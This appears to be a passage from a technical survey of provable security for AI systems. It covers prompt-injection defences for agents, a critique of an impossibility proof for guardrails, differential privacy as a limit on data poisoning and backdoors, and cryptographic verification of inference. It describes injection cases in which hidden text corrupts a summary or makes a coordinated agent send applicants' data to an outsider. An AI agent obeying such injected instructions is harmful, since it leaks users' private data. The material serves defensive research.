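Even when part of a system's design is backed by a proof, a count of zero successful attacks is still a test result. Narisetty and colleagues warn that most such counts come from fixed collections of attacks. They tried an adaptive attack on Progent, a system that checks each use of a tool against a list of rules. Progent cut the success rate of standard attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and the adaptive attack succeeded only 2.6% of the time. This is encouraging, but they tested only one kind of adaptive attack, on a small model, and the attack may have been weak.

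### What can still go wrong

CaMeL protects an agent's actions, but an attacker can still corrupt the text it writes. If Alice asks for a summary of a report, instructions hidden in the report can make the summary misleading, and no policy on tool use will detect this. CaMeL's records of where data came from can also be wrong from the start. If Alice pastes an attacker's text into her own request, the system treats that text as hers.

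Information can also leak through the agent's behaviour. Suppose a program sends a reminder only if Alice's bank balance is low. Even if the reminder contains no private data, anyone who sees it learns that the balance is low. The guarantee for FIDES covers data that the agent sends directly, but not leaks of this kind. CaMeL's developers demonstrated two such side channels in their own system.

Asking the user to approve risky actions gives limited protection. *FLOWSH* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) cites a report by Anthropic that users approve about 93% of the permission requests from its coding agent. The protection also depends on what the user approves. Dongol analyses an agent that needs the user's permission for each message it sends. If the user agrees to one message without approving its exact text, an injected instruction can use that permission to send private data instead.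 Approving the exact text ensures that nothing else is sent, but someone who observes the timing of messages could still learn whether a private value is the same as the approved text.

Dongol's standard for these proofs is that an attacker must not learn more than he could from an agent that does the same task but never obeys injected text. One theorem shows that an agent meets this standard under a simple rule: when it first reads untrusted text, it permanently loses every tool that an injection could use. The proof assumes, among other things, that each injected instruction causes a single use of a tool. The rule also prevents the agent from replying to an email it has just read, if sending is one of those tools. An agent that refuses every action would also meet the standard, so developers have to test usefulness separately.

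### Several agents, screens and command lines

CaMeL's guarantee can fail when protected agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which one agent looks up job applicants in a database and a second sends a summary to a colleague. A coordinating agent includes the summary in its instructions to the second agent. The second agent trusts those instructions, so it treats an instruction hidden in the database as if it came from the user. In their demonstration, the second agent sent the applicants' data to an outsider, even though CaMeL protected each agent individually.

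The multi-CaMeL defence sends instructions and untrusted data between agents separately. Attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without protection, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. Multi-CaMeL completed fewer tasks, but the loss was modest with the strongest models.

Agents that operate a computer through its screen are harder to protect, because they normally look at the screen before deciding on each step. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write a program in advance that covered everything that might appear. These programs had about 40 branches on average, compared with about four for AgentDojo. The agents kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. False information on the screen can still steer the program into the wrong branch, and policies help little because a click can do anything from closing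 a window to deleting a file.

A command line raises a similar problem, since it is hard to predict what a command will do. Kim and colleagues' system, FLOWSH, runs the command in isolation, records which files and websites the command reads, and checks any file changes against a policy before applying them. It also blocks network requests that would break the policy. No attack succeeded in their tests. Compared with a permissive sandbox that asked for approval whenever it could not guarantee safety, FLOWSH needed 5.8 times fewer approvals per completed office task and 22.5 times fewer on a benchmark of command-line tasks. Its task completion rate was 8 to 10 percentage points lower.

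### Whether guardrails can ever be complete

One might hope that filters will improve until no harmful prompt gets past them. Vassilev (2026), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, argues that this is impossible. NIST, where he works, announced the result in June 2026 as a proof that "no finite set of guardrails" is robust against all adversarial prompts. It builds on Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which says roughly that any consistent set of rules for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. The argument has six steps:

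1. A policy divides all possible prompts into permitted and forbidden ones. The guardrails are a checker that accepts a statement only if it can verify a proof of it.
2. There are infinitely many forbidden prompts, because adding harmless text to a forbidden prompt produces a longer one.
3. Take a large number $n$ and consider the statement "every program that outputs the prompt $x$ is longer than $n$ bits". Only finitely many programs have $n$ bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. The statement is therefore true for infinitely many forbidden prompts.
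4. Suppose the checker could verify a proof of this statement for some forbidden $x$. A program could then search through all forbidden prompts and all proofs until it found such a case, and output $x$. The program needs a fixed amount of code plus about $\log_2 n$ bits to store $n$. For large $n$ it is shorter than $n$ bits, which contradicts the statement.
5. The checker can therefore never verify the statement, even when it is true.
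6. Some adversarial prompts will therefore evade any policy.

The last step does not follow. The fact that the checker cannot verify concerns the shortest program that outputs $x$, whereas a guardrail has to determine whether $x$ is forbidden, which may be much easier. For example, a policy that forbids every prompt containing the word "budget" forbids infinitely many prompts, so the first five steps apply to it, yet a one-line filter enforces it perfectly. Step 4 also assumes that a program can pick out the forbidden prompts among all prompts up to a given length, and such a program would itself be a perfect guardrail.

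Vassilev gives a second version for real systems, which accept prompts only up to a maximum length. But this limit makes the number of possible prompts finite, so a complete list of the forbidden ones would be a perfect filter. Such a list is logically possible, though nobody could compile it in practice.

The conclusion may still be true for policies that depend on meaning, such as a ban on helping with fraud. The record of broken defences supports it, and cryptographers, starting from different premises, have proved limits on filters. But it would not apply to every restricted task. A developer whose system accepts only 20 fixed commands can check all 20. An agent with no means of sending email cannot send any, whatever it reads, and this guarantee doesn't depend on recognising harmful prompts.

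The argument also doesn't establish how often guardrails fail. Its conclusion would hold for a filter that misses one prompt in a trillion and for one that misses half. NIST notes that the proof doesn't show attackers how to find the prompts that get through. Vassilev recommends constantly searching for new attacks, updating the guardrails and limiting the damage when an attack succeeds, so that finding new attacks takes more resources than attackers have.

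## Differential privacy and the resistance to poisoning it implies

Differential privacy limits how much any single record can influence the result of a calculation. Dwork and colleagues introduced it in 2006 to protect the people whose records are in a data set. The limit also applies to a record planted by an attacker, so differentially private training also resists a small amount of poison, without having to recognise it.

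### What the definition promises

The simplest example is randomised response, a technique for asking embarrassing questions in surveys. Suppose a researcher asks people whether they have ever evaded tax. Each person flips a coin in secret. On heads, he answers truthfully. On tails, he flips again and answers "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. A tax evader therefore answers "yes" with probability 75%, and anyone else with probability 25%. The researcher can still estimate the share of evaders. If 40% of a large sample answer "yes", the share is about 30%, because $0.3 \times 0.75 + 0.7 \times 0.25 = 0.4$. But one person's "yes" is weak evidence of evasion, since an evader is only three times as likely to give that answer as anyone else.

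The general definition compares two data sets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record. A randomised algorithm $M$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set $S$ of possible results,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta.$$

In the survey, $e^{\varepsilon} = 3$, so $\varepsilon$ is about 1.1, and $\delta$ is 0. The smaller $\varepsilon$ is, the less the result depends on any one record.

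The term $\delta$ allows rare results that break the $e^{\varepsilon}$ limit, and it must be very small. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Noise for Group Privacy in Subsampled Mechanisms*, point out that if $\delta$ is as large as one over the number of records, an algorithm can meet the definition by publishing one randomly chosen record in full.

The definition assumes nothing about where the data come from, because the inequality must hold for every pair of data sets. It also assumes nothing about the attacker, who may know every record but one and have unlimited computing power. Suppose he already believes there is a 1% chance that a certain person evaded tax. A "yes" in the survey multiplies the odds by three and raises the chance to about 3%, whatever his belief was based on. He may still learn from the survey that evasion is common in that person's profession, but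 he could learn this even if the person had refused to take part.

### Post-processing, composition and groups

Three consequences of the definition make it useful. The first, called post-processing, is that any further calculation on a private result is equally private, provided it doesn't use the data again. A private model therefore stays private however its owner uses it.

The second is composition. If a researcher repeats the survey with the same people and fresh coins, an evader is nine times as likely as a non-evader to answer "yes" both times. The factors multiply, so the values of $\varepsilon$ add. This is why practitioners speak of a privacy budget, with each use of the data consuming part of it.

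The third, group privacy, matters most for poisoning. Replacing $k$ records is the same as replacing one record $k$ times, and each replacement can change a probability by a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$. The limit for the whole group is therefore $e^{k\varepsilon}$, and $\delta$ grows to

$$\frac{e^{k\varepsilon}-1}{e^{\varepsilon}-1}\,\delta.$$

### Training a network privately

The usual way to train a network privately is DP-SGD, a modified gradient descent that Abadi and colleagues published in 2016. Each training step has five parts:

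1. Put each record into the batch at random, independently of the others, with a small probability $\gamma$.
2. Compute a separate gradient for each record in the batch, and shorten any gradient longer than a limit $C$ to length $C$. This is called clipping.
3. Add up the clipped gradients, and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma C$ to every coordinate of the sum.
4. Divide by the expected batch size and update the parameters as usual.
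5. Add the privacy cost of the step to a running total, and stop when the budget is spent.

Clipping prevents any record from moving the sum of gradients by more than $C$, and the noise makes a shift of that size hard to detect. Krum and the other robust aggregation rules try to single out suspicious gradients, whereas clipping applies the same limit to every gradient, so a poisoned record gains no advantage by looking ordinary. Choosing records at random also helps, because a record that isn't in the batch cannot affect the step.

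Adding up the $\varepsilon$ of every step would greatly overstate the total after thousands of steps, so developers use accounting software that tracks the whole distribution of the privacy loss.

### A private language model

*VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model with one billion parameters that Google trained from the start with DP-SGD. At its release, it was the largest such model with open weights. The guarantee is $\varepsilon \le 2$ and $\delta \le 1.1 \times 10^{-10}$, where a record is a sequence of 1,024 tokens.

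Training took 100,000 steps on 2,048 of Google's AI chips, with about 518,000 sequences per batch. The batches had to be this large because of the noise. Its standard deviation was about $0.61C$ in each coordinate, so with a billion coordinates the noise vector was about $19{,}000C$ long. The gradients from a batch of 1,000 sequences would add up to a vector at most $1{,}000C$ long, much shorter than the noise. With 518,000 sequences, the sum can reach $518{,}000C$, but only if all the gradients point the same way.

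The table compares VaultGemma with two models that Google and OpenAI trained without privacy. Scores are percentages of correct answers.

| Test | VaultGemma, 1 billion parameters | Gemma 3, 1 billion | GPT-2, 1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (school science questions) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

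Sinha and colleagues conclude that private training now produces models about as useful as non-private ones from five years earlier. Some of the gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3 probably has other causes, since VaultGemma uses Gemma 2's older design and training recipe. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) measured how much of the models' writing was factually correct. On AI topics, the average was 43.2% for VaultGemma, 51.9% for Gemma 3 and 27.7% for GPT-2. On science topics, VaultGemma's 39.5% was barely better than GPT-2's 39.1%, while Gemma 3 reached 50.4%.

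In return, VaultGemma showed no sign of memorising its training text. The team took about a million training samples, gave the model 50 tokens from each and checked whether it produced the next 50. It never reproduced them, even approximately, whereas every earlier Gemma model sometimes did.

### What the promise leaves open

No rule determines the right value of $\varepsilon$, and values that give very different levels of protection all satisfy the definition of differential privacy. One record can change the probability of a result by about 11% when $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, by a factor of 7.4 when it is 2, and by a factor of 22,000 when it is 10.

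The guarantee also depends on what counts as one record. VaultGemma's guarantee covers single sequences, so a document that fills ten of them gets much weaker protection. Google's sampling could include the same document up to seven times, and repeated sequences count as separate records. By group privacy, the limit for seven copies of a sequence is $e^{14}$, or about 1.2 million. The 13 trillion tokens in the collection make roughly 13 billion sequences, so VaultGemma's $\delta$ is close to one over the number of records. DP-SGD never publishes a raw record, but an algorithm that did could satisfy the same $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$.

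Some loss of accuracy is unavoidable, because an algorithm that barely reacts to any one record cannot learn a fact that appears in only one, whether that record is clean or poisoned. The loss is greatest for rare facts, which fits VaultGemma's low score in general knowledge.

Software mistakes can void the guarantee unnoticed, because a model trained with too little noise works at least as well as one trained with enough. *Better Gaussian Mechanism using Correlated Noise* (2024) cites research that found "widespread underestimation of sensitivity" in privacy libraries. Sensitivity is the largest effect that one record can have on the exact result, and it determines how much noise is necessary. The paper also cites work on attacks that exploit the limited precision of computer arithmetic. The guarantee depends on how batches are sampled, too. The accounting for VaultGemma assumes that each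 sequence enters each batch independently, and its developers had to build this sampling into their data pipeline because it produces batches of varying size, which slow down training.

### A limit on what poison can achieve

*Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (Ma, Zhu and Hsu, 2019) works out what differential privacy implies for poisoning. It assumes an attacker who knows the training data, the algorithm and the distribution of the noise, but not the noise drawn. The attacker can add, delete or alter up to $k$ records.

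Let $G(\theta) \ge 0$ measure how useful a trained model $\theta$ is to him. For example, $G$ could be 1 if the model misclassifies a picture he has chosen, and 0 otherwise. The average of a non-negative quantity is the integral of the probability that it exceeds $t$, over all positive $t$. If $\tilde D$ differs from the clean data $D$ in one record and the learner has $\delta = 0$, then each of these probabilities grows by at most a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$:

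$$\mathbb{E}\,G(M(\tilde D)) = \int_0^\infty \Pr[G(M(\tilde D)) > t]\,dt \;\le\; \int_0^\infty e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[G(M(D)) > t]\,dt = e^{\varepsilon}\,\mathbb{E}\,G(M(D)).$$

Repeating the argument for each of $k$ changed records gives a limit of $e^{k\varepsilon}$ times the clean average. The table shows how quickly this factor grows.

| Poisoned records | $\varepsilon = 0.1$ | $\varepsilon = 1$ |
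|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 2.7 | 22,000 |
| 40 | 55 | $2 \times 10^{17}$ |
| 100 | 22,000 | $3 \times 10^{43}$ |

Suppose training on clean data produces a model that misclassifies the chosen picture in 1% of runs. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, ten poisoned records can raise this to at most 2.7%, and 39 records to at most 49%. With 47 or more, the limit exceeds 100% and is useless. With $\varepsilon = 1$, this happens with five or more. In general, an attacker who wants to multiply their average gain by $\tau$ has to change at least $\ln(\tau)/\varepsilon$ records.

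The simple version of Rosenfeld and colleagues' label-flipping certificate is a case of group privacy, because flipping each binary label with probability $q$ is randomised response with $e^{\varepsilon} = (1-q)/q$.

The protection is weaker for algorithms with a positive $\delta$, such as DP-SGD. If $G$ is never above 1, the limit rises by the group $\delta$ term. With $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 10^{-5}$, this adds about 13 percentage points for ten poisoned records and more than 100 for thirteen. A positive $\delta$ can also allow an attack that would never succeed on clean data, which is impossible under pure privacy, where $\delta = 0$.

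The bound applies to any attacker's goal, including an error on a single picture or a response to a hidden trigger, whereas the guarantees of robust estimation can leave a rare input completely exposed. For VaultGemma, however, the bound covers hardly any poison. If a backdoor had a one-in-a-million chance of arising from clean data, the bound allows seven poisoned sequences to make it near-certain. For 250 sequences, the bound multiplies the clean-data probability by $e^{500}$. Seven sequences may well be far too few for a real attack, since each is one of 518,000 in any batch that contains it, but the bound does not rule out such an attack.

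### Why the protection fades

The exponential growth comes from assuming that every poisoned record has the largest possible effect, and all in the same direction. Real attacks do much less damage than this. Ma and colleagues attacked two kinds of private learner and found that their attacks worked better with more poisoned records and with a larger $\varepsilon$, as the theory predicts. In one test, they got a model with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ to classify a small cluster of patients with spinal abnormalities as healthy. In another, altering 100 of 1,598 wine records substantially raised the predicted quality of a bad wine. They suggest that their attacks may have done less damage than the bound permits because the attacks were too weak, or because the bound is loose, since it ignores how the learner works.

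Jiang and colleagues point out that the group guarantee is loose partly because the generic conversion from one record to a group ignores the random sampling in DP-SGD. If each record has a 1% chance of entering a batch, a batch contains on average 0.64 of 64 poisoned records, and hardly ever all 64. Accounting for this sampling let them protect groups with less than a tenth of the noise in several settings.

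A better analysis doesn't help if the attacker can add as many records as he likes. *Differential privacy and data poisoning*, a 2017 blog post, raised this objection and suggested using the guarantee where new identities are expensive. It gave the example of a film-rating service with 500,000 users and an average of 5,000 ratings per film. If 1% of the users are hostile, they can match the number of genuine ratings for an average film, and no algorithm could be expected to tell the two groups apart. But a single user who rates thousands of films to distort the results is a more practical threat, and differential privacy limits his influence if all of a user's ratings count as one record.

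### From privacy to certificates for single predictions

Ma and colleagues' bound concerns an average over training runs, while a certificate has to guarantee a particular answer. Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing the Antidote*, bridged the gap with a vote. They train many private models on the same data, each with fresh noise, and return the most common prediction. Suppose a private learner predicts class A for an input with probability at least $p_A$, and any other class with probability at most $p_B$. After $k$ changes to the data, and with $\delta = 0$, class A still wins if

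$$e^{-k\varepsilon}\,p_A > e^{k\varepsilon}\,p_B.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$, the prediction is safe against up to ten changed records. The votes only estimate the two probabilities, so training 1,000 models doesn't weaken the certificate. If the developer published all 1,000, that would weaken the privacy of the people in the data, because the models' privacy budgets add up.

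Liu and colleagues used a more refined measure of privacy and a new theorem about groups of records. On Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing, they reported 52.21% certified accuracy against 80 changed records, compared with at most 27.23% for earlier methods. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) points out that the theorem is wrong. The theorem correctly accounts for the chance that at least one of $r$ poisoned records enters a batch, but then assumes that together they can shift the sum of gradients no further than one record can. If all $r$ are in the batch, they can shift it $r$ times as far. Correcting the error means dividing the noise level by $r$ in the formula, so the 52.21% figure no longer has a valid proof.

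The 2026 paper also derives certificates for DP-SGD that are the strongest any proof can give if it treats the rest of the system as a black box. It uses the smallest valid $\delta$ for every $\varepsilon$, rather than a single pair of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, and treats each combination of added and deleted records separately. The defender still has to train many models, and the certificates weaken with longer training.

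Composition can also be used to certify predictions against backdoors. Separate certificates for the training data and the input may not cover these attacks. The 2026 paper treats training and prediction as one random process, with noise in both, and adds up their privacy losses. It also combines noise on the input with voting by models trained on separate parts of the data.

Suppose there are 100 parts, and the models vote "cat" on 95% of noisy copies of a picture, averaged over all parts. An attacker who corrupts ten parts can at worst remove ten percentage points of "cat" votes. The models for the other 90 parts then vote "cat" on at least $0.85/0.90$, or 94.4%, of their copies. If the noise has $\sigma = 0.5$ and the attacker also changes the picture by 0.2, the smoothing formula lowers this to 88.4%. Across all 100 parts, "cat" keeps at least $0.9 \times 88.4\%$, or about 80%, of the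 votes, so the prediction does not change. The experiments covered only handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, and a visible sticker would usually change a picture by far more than 0.2.

### Pixels as records

In differential privacy, a record need not describe a person. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018) treated a picture as a database and its pixels as the records. If a classifier's scores are differentially private with respect to the pixels, a small change to the picture cannot change the average scores much.

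Their system, PixelDP, adds noise either to the picture or after an early layer of the network. In the second case, the developer must limit how strongly the layers before the noise can react to a change in the picture. The layers after it need no special treatment, because post-processing extends the guarantee to whatever they compute. The system runs the network many times with fresh noise and averages the scores, which lie between 0 and 1. If $A_y$ is the average score of the predicted class and $A_j$ that of the runner-up, no change within the chosen distance can alter the prediction as long as

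$$A_y > e^{2\varepsilon} A_j + (1 + e^{\varepsilon})\,\delta.$$

One factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$ allows for a fall in the top score and the other for a rise in the runner-up's. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, $\delta = 0.05$ and a runner-up at 0.1, the top score must exceed 0.40. A $\delta$ of 0.05 would be unacceptable for protecting people's privacy, but here it only raises the threshold. The certificate can be wrong only because the averages are estimated from a limited number of runs.

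PixelDP was the first certified defence to work on a large network for ImageNet photographs. It was an early form of randomised smoothing, for which Cohen and colleagues later proved a larger certified radius. PixelDP does not protect the privacy of people in the training data, because its noise only hides details of the picture the network is classifying.

### When robust estimates become private, and the reverse

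Dwork and Lei connected the two fields in 2009 by using robust statistics such as the median to build private estimators. Tolerating a fraction of corrupt records does not automatically make an estimator nearly private, although privacy only limits the effect of changing one record. *Private Robust Estimation by Stabilizing Convex Relaxations* (2021) gives two reasons. Robustness theorems assume well-behaved honest data, while privacy must hold for any data. Privacy also requires that ordinary records, as well as outliers, have little influence. For example, the median of 501 zeros and 500 values of 1,000 is 0, but changing a single zero to 1,000 moves the median to 1,000.

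A general method for converting robust estimators into differentially private ones became available around 2022. It gives each possible answer a score $s$, the number of records that would have to change for the robust estimator to return that answer. It then draws an answer at random, with probability proportional to the weight $e^{-\varepsilon s/2}$. Changing one record changes every score by at most 1. Each weight and the sum of the weights therefore change by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon/2}$, so each probability changes by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$.

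For example, the median of 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 is 4. If the answer must be a whole number from 0 to 10, moving the median to 3 or 5 takes one change, moving it to 2 or 6 takes two, and moving it anywhere else takes three. With $\varepsilon = 2$, the method returns 4 about 43% of the time and a number from 3 to 5 about 75% of the time. With thousands of records, distant answers would require so many changes that the method would practically never return them. For the same reason, a more robust estimator has a more accurate private version.

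Asi, Ullman and Zakynthinou (2023), in *From Robustness to Privacy and Back*, proved that this kind of conversion is the best possible strategy for estimating low-dimensional quantities, and that the smallest worst-case errors achievable under robustness and under privacy are equivalent in that setting. The conversion works for any robust algorithm, but it is slow even if the original is fast, because it has to score every possible answer. It also needs more data in high dimensions, where distant answers vastly outnumber close ones, to make the combined probability of the distant answers small. Hopkins, Kamath and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness Implies Privacy in Statistical Estimation*, nevertheless obtained nearly optimal results for many high-dimensional problems. They found efficient versions for special cases, including the mean and covariance of Gaussian data, and these also tolerate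 a nearly optimal fraction of corrupt records.

The reverse direction follows from group privacy. If a private estimator with $\delta = 0$ gives a bad answer on clean data with probability $\beta$, then with $k$ corrupt records it does so with probability at most $e^{k\varepsilon}\beta$. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\beta$ of one in a million, the chance of a bad answer stays below one half with up to 131 corrupt records. For the same guarantee with 500 corrupt records, which is 5% of a dataset of 10,000, $\beta$ must be below about $10^{-22}$, because the factor grows to $e^{50}$. Some private estimators of simple quantities can reach such a low failure probability with enough data, but the error rate of a deep network that errs on 1% of clean inputs is far too high.

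## What cryptographic protocols guarantee about training and prediction

Unlike differential privacy, most cryptographic guarantees assume that the attacker's computing power is limited. In return, they can ensure, for example, that an attacker cannot forge a signature on any message. Cryptographic protocols can also prove that a data set has not changed since its publisher signed it, or that a company ran the model it advertises. They don't show whether the original data was trustworthy.

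### The forging game

Cryptographers define security as a game between an attacker and a referee. In a signature scheme, the owner of a private key signs messages, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signatures. The forging game has three steps:

1. The referee generates a pair of keys and gives the attacker the public one.
2. The attacker chooses messages, one after another, and the referee signs each of them.
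3. The attacker produces a message and a signature. He wins if the signature passes the check and the referee never signed that message.

The scheme is secure if every attacker with feasible computing power has only a negligible chance of winning. Forging any new message counts as a win, even if the message is meaningless, so nobody has to predict which forgeries would be useful.

The limit on computing power is necessary because an unlimited attacker could try every private key until one fits. Even a limited attacker might guess the right key, so the guarantee has to allow a negligible chance of success. Formally, the attacker's running time may grow no faster than a fixed power of the key length $n$, and his chance of winning must eventually fall below $1/n^c$ for every $c$. Designers often aim for 128 bits of security, meaning the best known attack takes about $2^{128}$ steps. A machine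 performing a billion billion steps per second since the Big Bang would have completed about 0.1% of them.

RSA, one of the oldest signature schemes, shows how demanding the game is. The public key consists of an exponent $e$ and a number $N$ that is the product of two secret primes. In the simplest version, textbook RSA, the signature on a number $m$ is the number $s$ for which $s^e$ leaves the remainder $m$ when divided by $N$. Someone who knows the primes can easily find $s$.

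With $N = 55$ and $e = 3$, the signature on 2 is 18, because $18^3 = 5{,}832$ leaves the remainder 2 when divided by 55. The signature on 3 is 42. An attacker who gets both from the referee multiplies them to get 756, which leaves the remainder 41. Since $41^3 = 68{,}921$ leaves the remainder 6, 41 is a valid signature on 6, and the attacker wins without finding the primes 5 and 11. The same attack would work with larger primes.

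In September 2026, researchers published a new attack on RSA that forges signatures without factoring $N$ (Slashdot, *There's a New Way to Break RSA Encryption*, 2026). *Novel attack slashes computing power needed to crack textbook RSA cryptography* (Ferreira, 2026) describes the attack as not yet very practical, though within reach of states.

### What a reduction proves

Most software signs a hash of the message instead of the message itself. Multiplying two signatures then gives a signature on the product of two hashes, and to use it, the attacker would have to find a message with that hash. To show that other attacks fail too, cryptographers use a reduction, which converts any successful method of forgery into a method for solving a mathematical problem they believe is hard.

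The hard problem here is to find the $e$-th root of a random number $y$, that is, a number whose $e$-th power leaves the remainder $y$. Suppose a forger wins with probability $p$ and asks for the hashes of at most $q$ messages, including the one he forges. Someone who wants the root of $y$ can run the forger, play the referee, and make up the hashes as he goes along:

1. For most messages, he picks a random number $r$ and gives $r^e$ as the hash. He already knows that $r$ is the signature, so he can sign without the private key.
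2. For one message, chosen at random, he gives $y$ as the hash.
3. If the forger forges a signature on that message, the signature is the root of $y$.

This works with probability at least $p/q$. A forger that succeeds half the time and makes a million hash queries yields the root about once in two million runs. If each run takes $2^{40}$ steps, finding the root takes about $2^{61}$ steps. So if finding roots takes far more computation than that, no such forger can exist.

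The proof treats the hash function as a source of random numbers, which real hash functions only resemble. It also assumes without proving that finding roots is hard. The evidence for this hardness assumption is that many people have looked for a fast method without finding one.

### A proof about software

A reduction applies to a mathematical description of a scheme, but a programming error can make the software behave differently. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) closed much of this gap for Signal, a widely used protocol for encrypted messages. AI agents at Google DeepMind proved that Signal's compiled code, down to individual machine instructions, has several security properties, including forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals today's keys can't read earlier messages.

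The proof assistant Lean checked the agents' proofs, which run to about 6.5 million lines. People therefore don't have to trust the agents, but they do have to trust about 26,000 lines that define the security properties and the effect of each machine instruction. The work took four weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026). As a check, the team put two historical bugs back into the code, and Lean confirmed proofs that each bug violated a security theorem.

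The result covers a small test program that uses Signal's code for conversations between two people. It excludes key generation and assumes that the underlying encryption and signature schemes are secure.

### How assumptions age

Anyone who factors an RSA key's modulus $N$ can compute the private key, so $N$ must be too long to factor. Certificate authorities are companies that vouch for the identity of websites, and in 1999 the Netscape browser trusted one whose RSA key was only 512 bits long. McPherrin (2026), in *I’ve factored the RSA keys of a Certificate Authority…*, describes factoring that key with free software on his desktop computer. If a publisher had signed a data set with that key, anyone could now alter the data and sign it again.

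The record for RSA challenge numbers rose twice in September 2026, first to 862 bits and 16 days later to 896. The post *New RSA number factored* puts the security of an 862-bit key at about 74 bits. Weis (2026) factored the 896-bit number with Anthropic's model Claude and published its primes in *RSA-896*. Eisele (2026) reports in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* that this took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, equivalent to running about 1,100 graphics processors at once. Ivezic (2026) judged at the time, in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, that 2,048-bit keys still could not be factored without a quantum computer.

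Better mathematics can weaken a cryptographic assumption faster than better hardware can. In a joint statement in December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They have kept the details secret and see no immediate threat to the public. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Matthew Prince, the head of Cloudflare, who was briefed on the findings and advises assuming that they affect anything based on RSA or elliptic curves.

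The newer post-quantum standards, designed to resist quantum computers, do not share these weaknesses, but Anthropic has found a quantum attack on some of the lattice problems behind them. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, even $2^{1000}$ operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions of the current standards with this attack. The group expects the attack to improve and recommends building systems in which each scheme is easy to replace.

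When a cryptographic assumption turns out to be false, every reduction based on it remains valid but no longer shows that any scheme is secure. Users then have to move to a scheme based on a different assumption. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems by mid-2027.

### Computing on data that nobody may see

Secure multi-party computation lets several parties compute a result from their combined data without showing the data to one another. Suppose three hospitals want to know how many cases of a disease they have in total. Each hospital splits its count into three random-looking shares that add up to the count, ignoring multiples of 1,000, and sends one share to each of three separately run computers.

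| | Computer 1 | Computer 2 | Computer 3 | Sum, ignoring thousands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 412 | 250 | 350 | 12 |
| Hospital B | 105 | 600 | 325 | 30 |
| Hospital C | 731 | 94 | 182 | 7 |
| Total | 248 | 944 | 857 | 49 |

Each computer adds up its column and publishes the total. The three totals give 49, the correct number of cases. Any two shares of a hospital's number are random and reveal nothing about it, so the numbers stay secret unless all three computers collude. Training a model this way is slow because the computers have to exchange messages to multiply shared numbers. Stronger protocols also detect a computer that deviates from the agreed steps.

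The security definition compares the protocol with an imaginary trusted person who collects everyone's data, does the calculation and announces only the result. A protocol is secure if a cheating participant can achieve nothing they couldn't achieve with the trusted person. Since a participant could give the trusted person false data, the definition allows false inputs. If Hospital C enters 700 instead of 7, the total is 742 and the protocol still meets the definition.

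### Proving that a computation was run

Someone who uses a language model over the internet can't see which model produced the answer. A cryptographic proof can show that the answer came from a particular model, and checking the proof can take much less work than running the model again.

A simple example is the multiplication of two matrices, the most common operation in a neural network. Suppose a server claims that $AB = C$ for matrices with 5,000 rows and columns. Redoing the multiplication in the usual way takes 125 billion small multiplications. The client can instead pick a random vector $r$ and check whether

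$$A(Br) = Cr,$$

which takes 75 million. If the arithmetic uses remainders modulo a prime $P$, a wrong $C$ passes with probability at most $1/P$. The server must not know $r$ before it fixes $C$, or it could choose a wrong $C$ that passes.

Practical systems extend this idea to whole networks. The server first publishes a commitment, a short string that binds it to one set of weights. It then proves that those weights produce the given output from the given input. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) defines such a proof as sound if any efficient cheating prover has only a negligible chance of proving a false statement. The proof is zero-knowledge if it reveals nothing except that the statement is true, so a company can keep its weights secret.

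*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) presents a system that proves every token of a language model's reply. The calculation behind the proof uses only whole numbers, because floating-point results vary slightly with the hardware and the order of operations. The proof therefore covers a rounded version of the model. On ordinary text, the rounded version of the 32-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5 picks the same next token as the original 86.3% of the time.

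The table compares Sable with FlashProve, an Anthropic system that Solberg also describes, and with two measurements of other systems, each from a 2026 paper. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* used ordinary processors, and *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* tested zkLLM, a system from 2024.

| Measurement | Model | Parameters | What was proved | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
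| *Bits Under ZK-LLM* | GPT-2 Large | 0.8 billion | 16 tokens | 526 s |
| zkLLM | Llama 2 | 7 billion | one inference | 388 s |
| Sable | Qwen2.5 | 32 billion | 4,096 tokens | 93 s |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick | 401 billion, of which each token uses 16 billion | 24 texts of 1,024 tokens | about 220 s |

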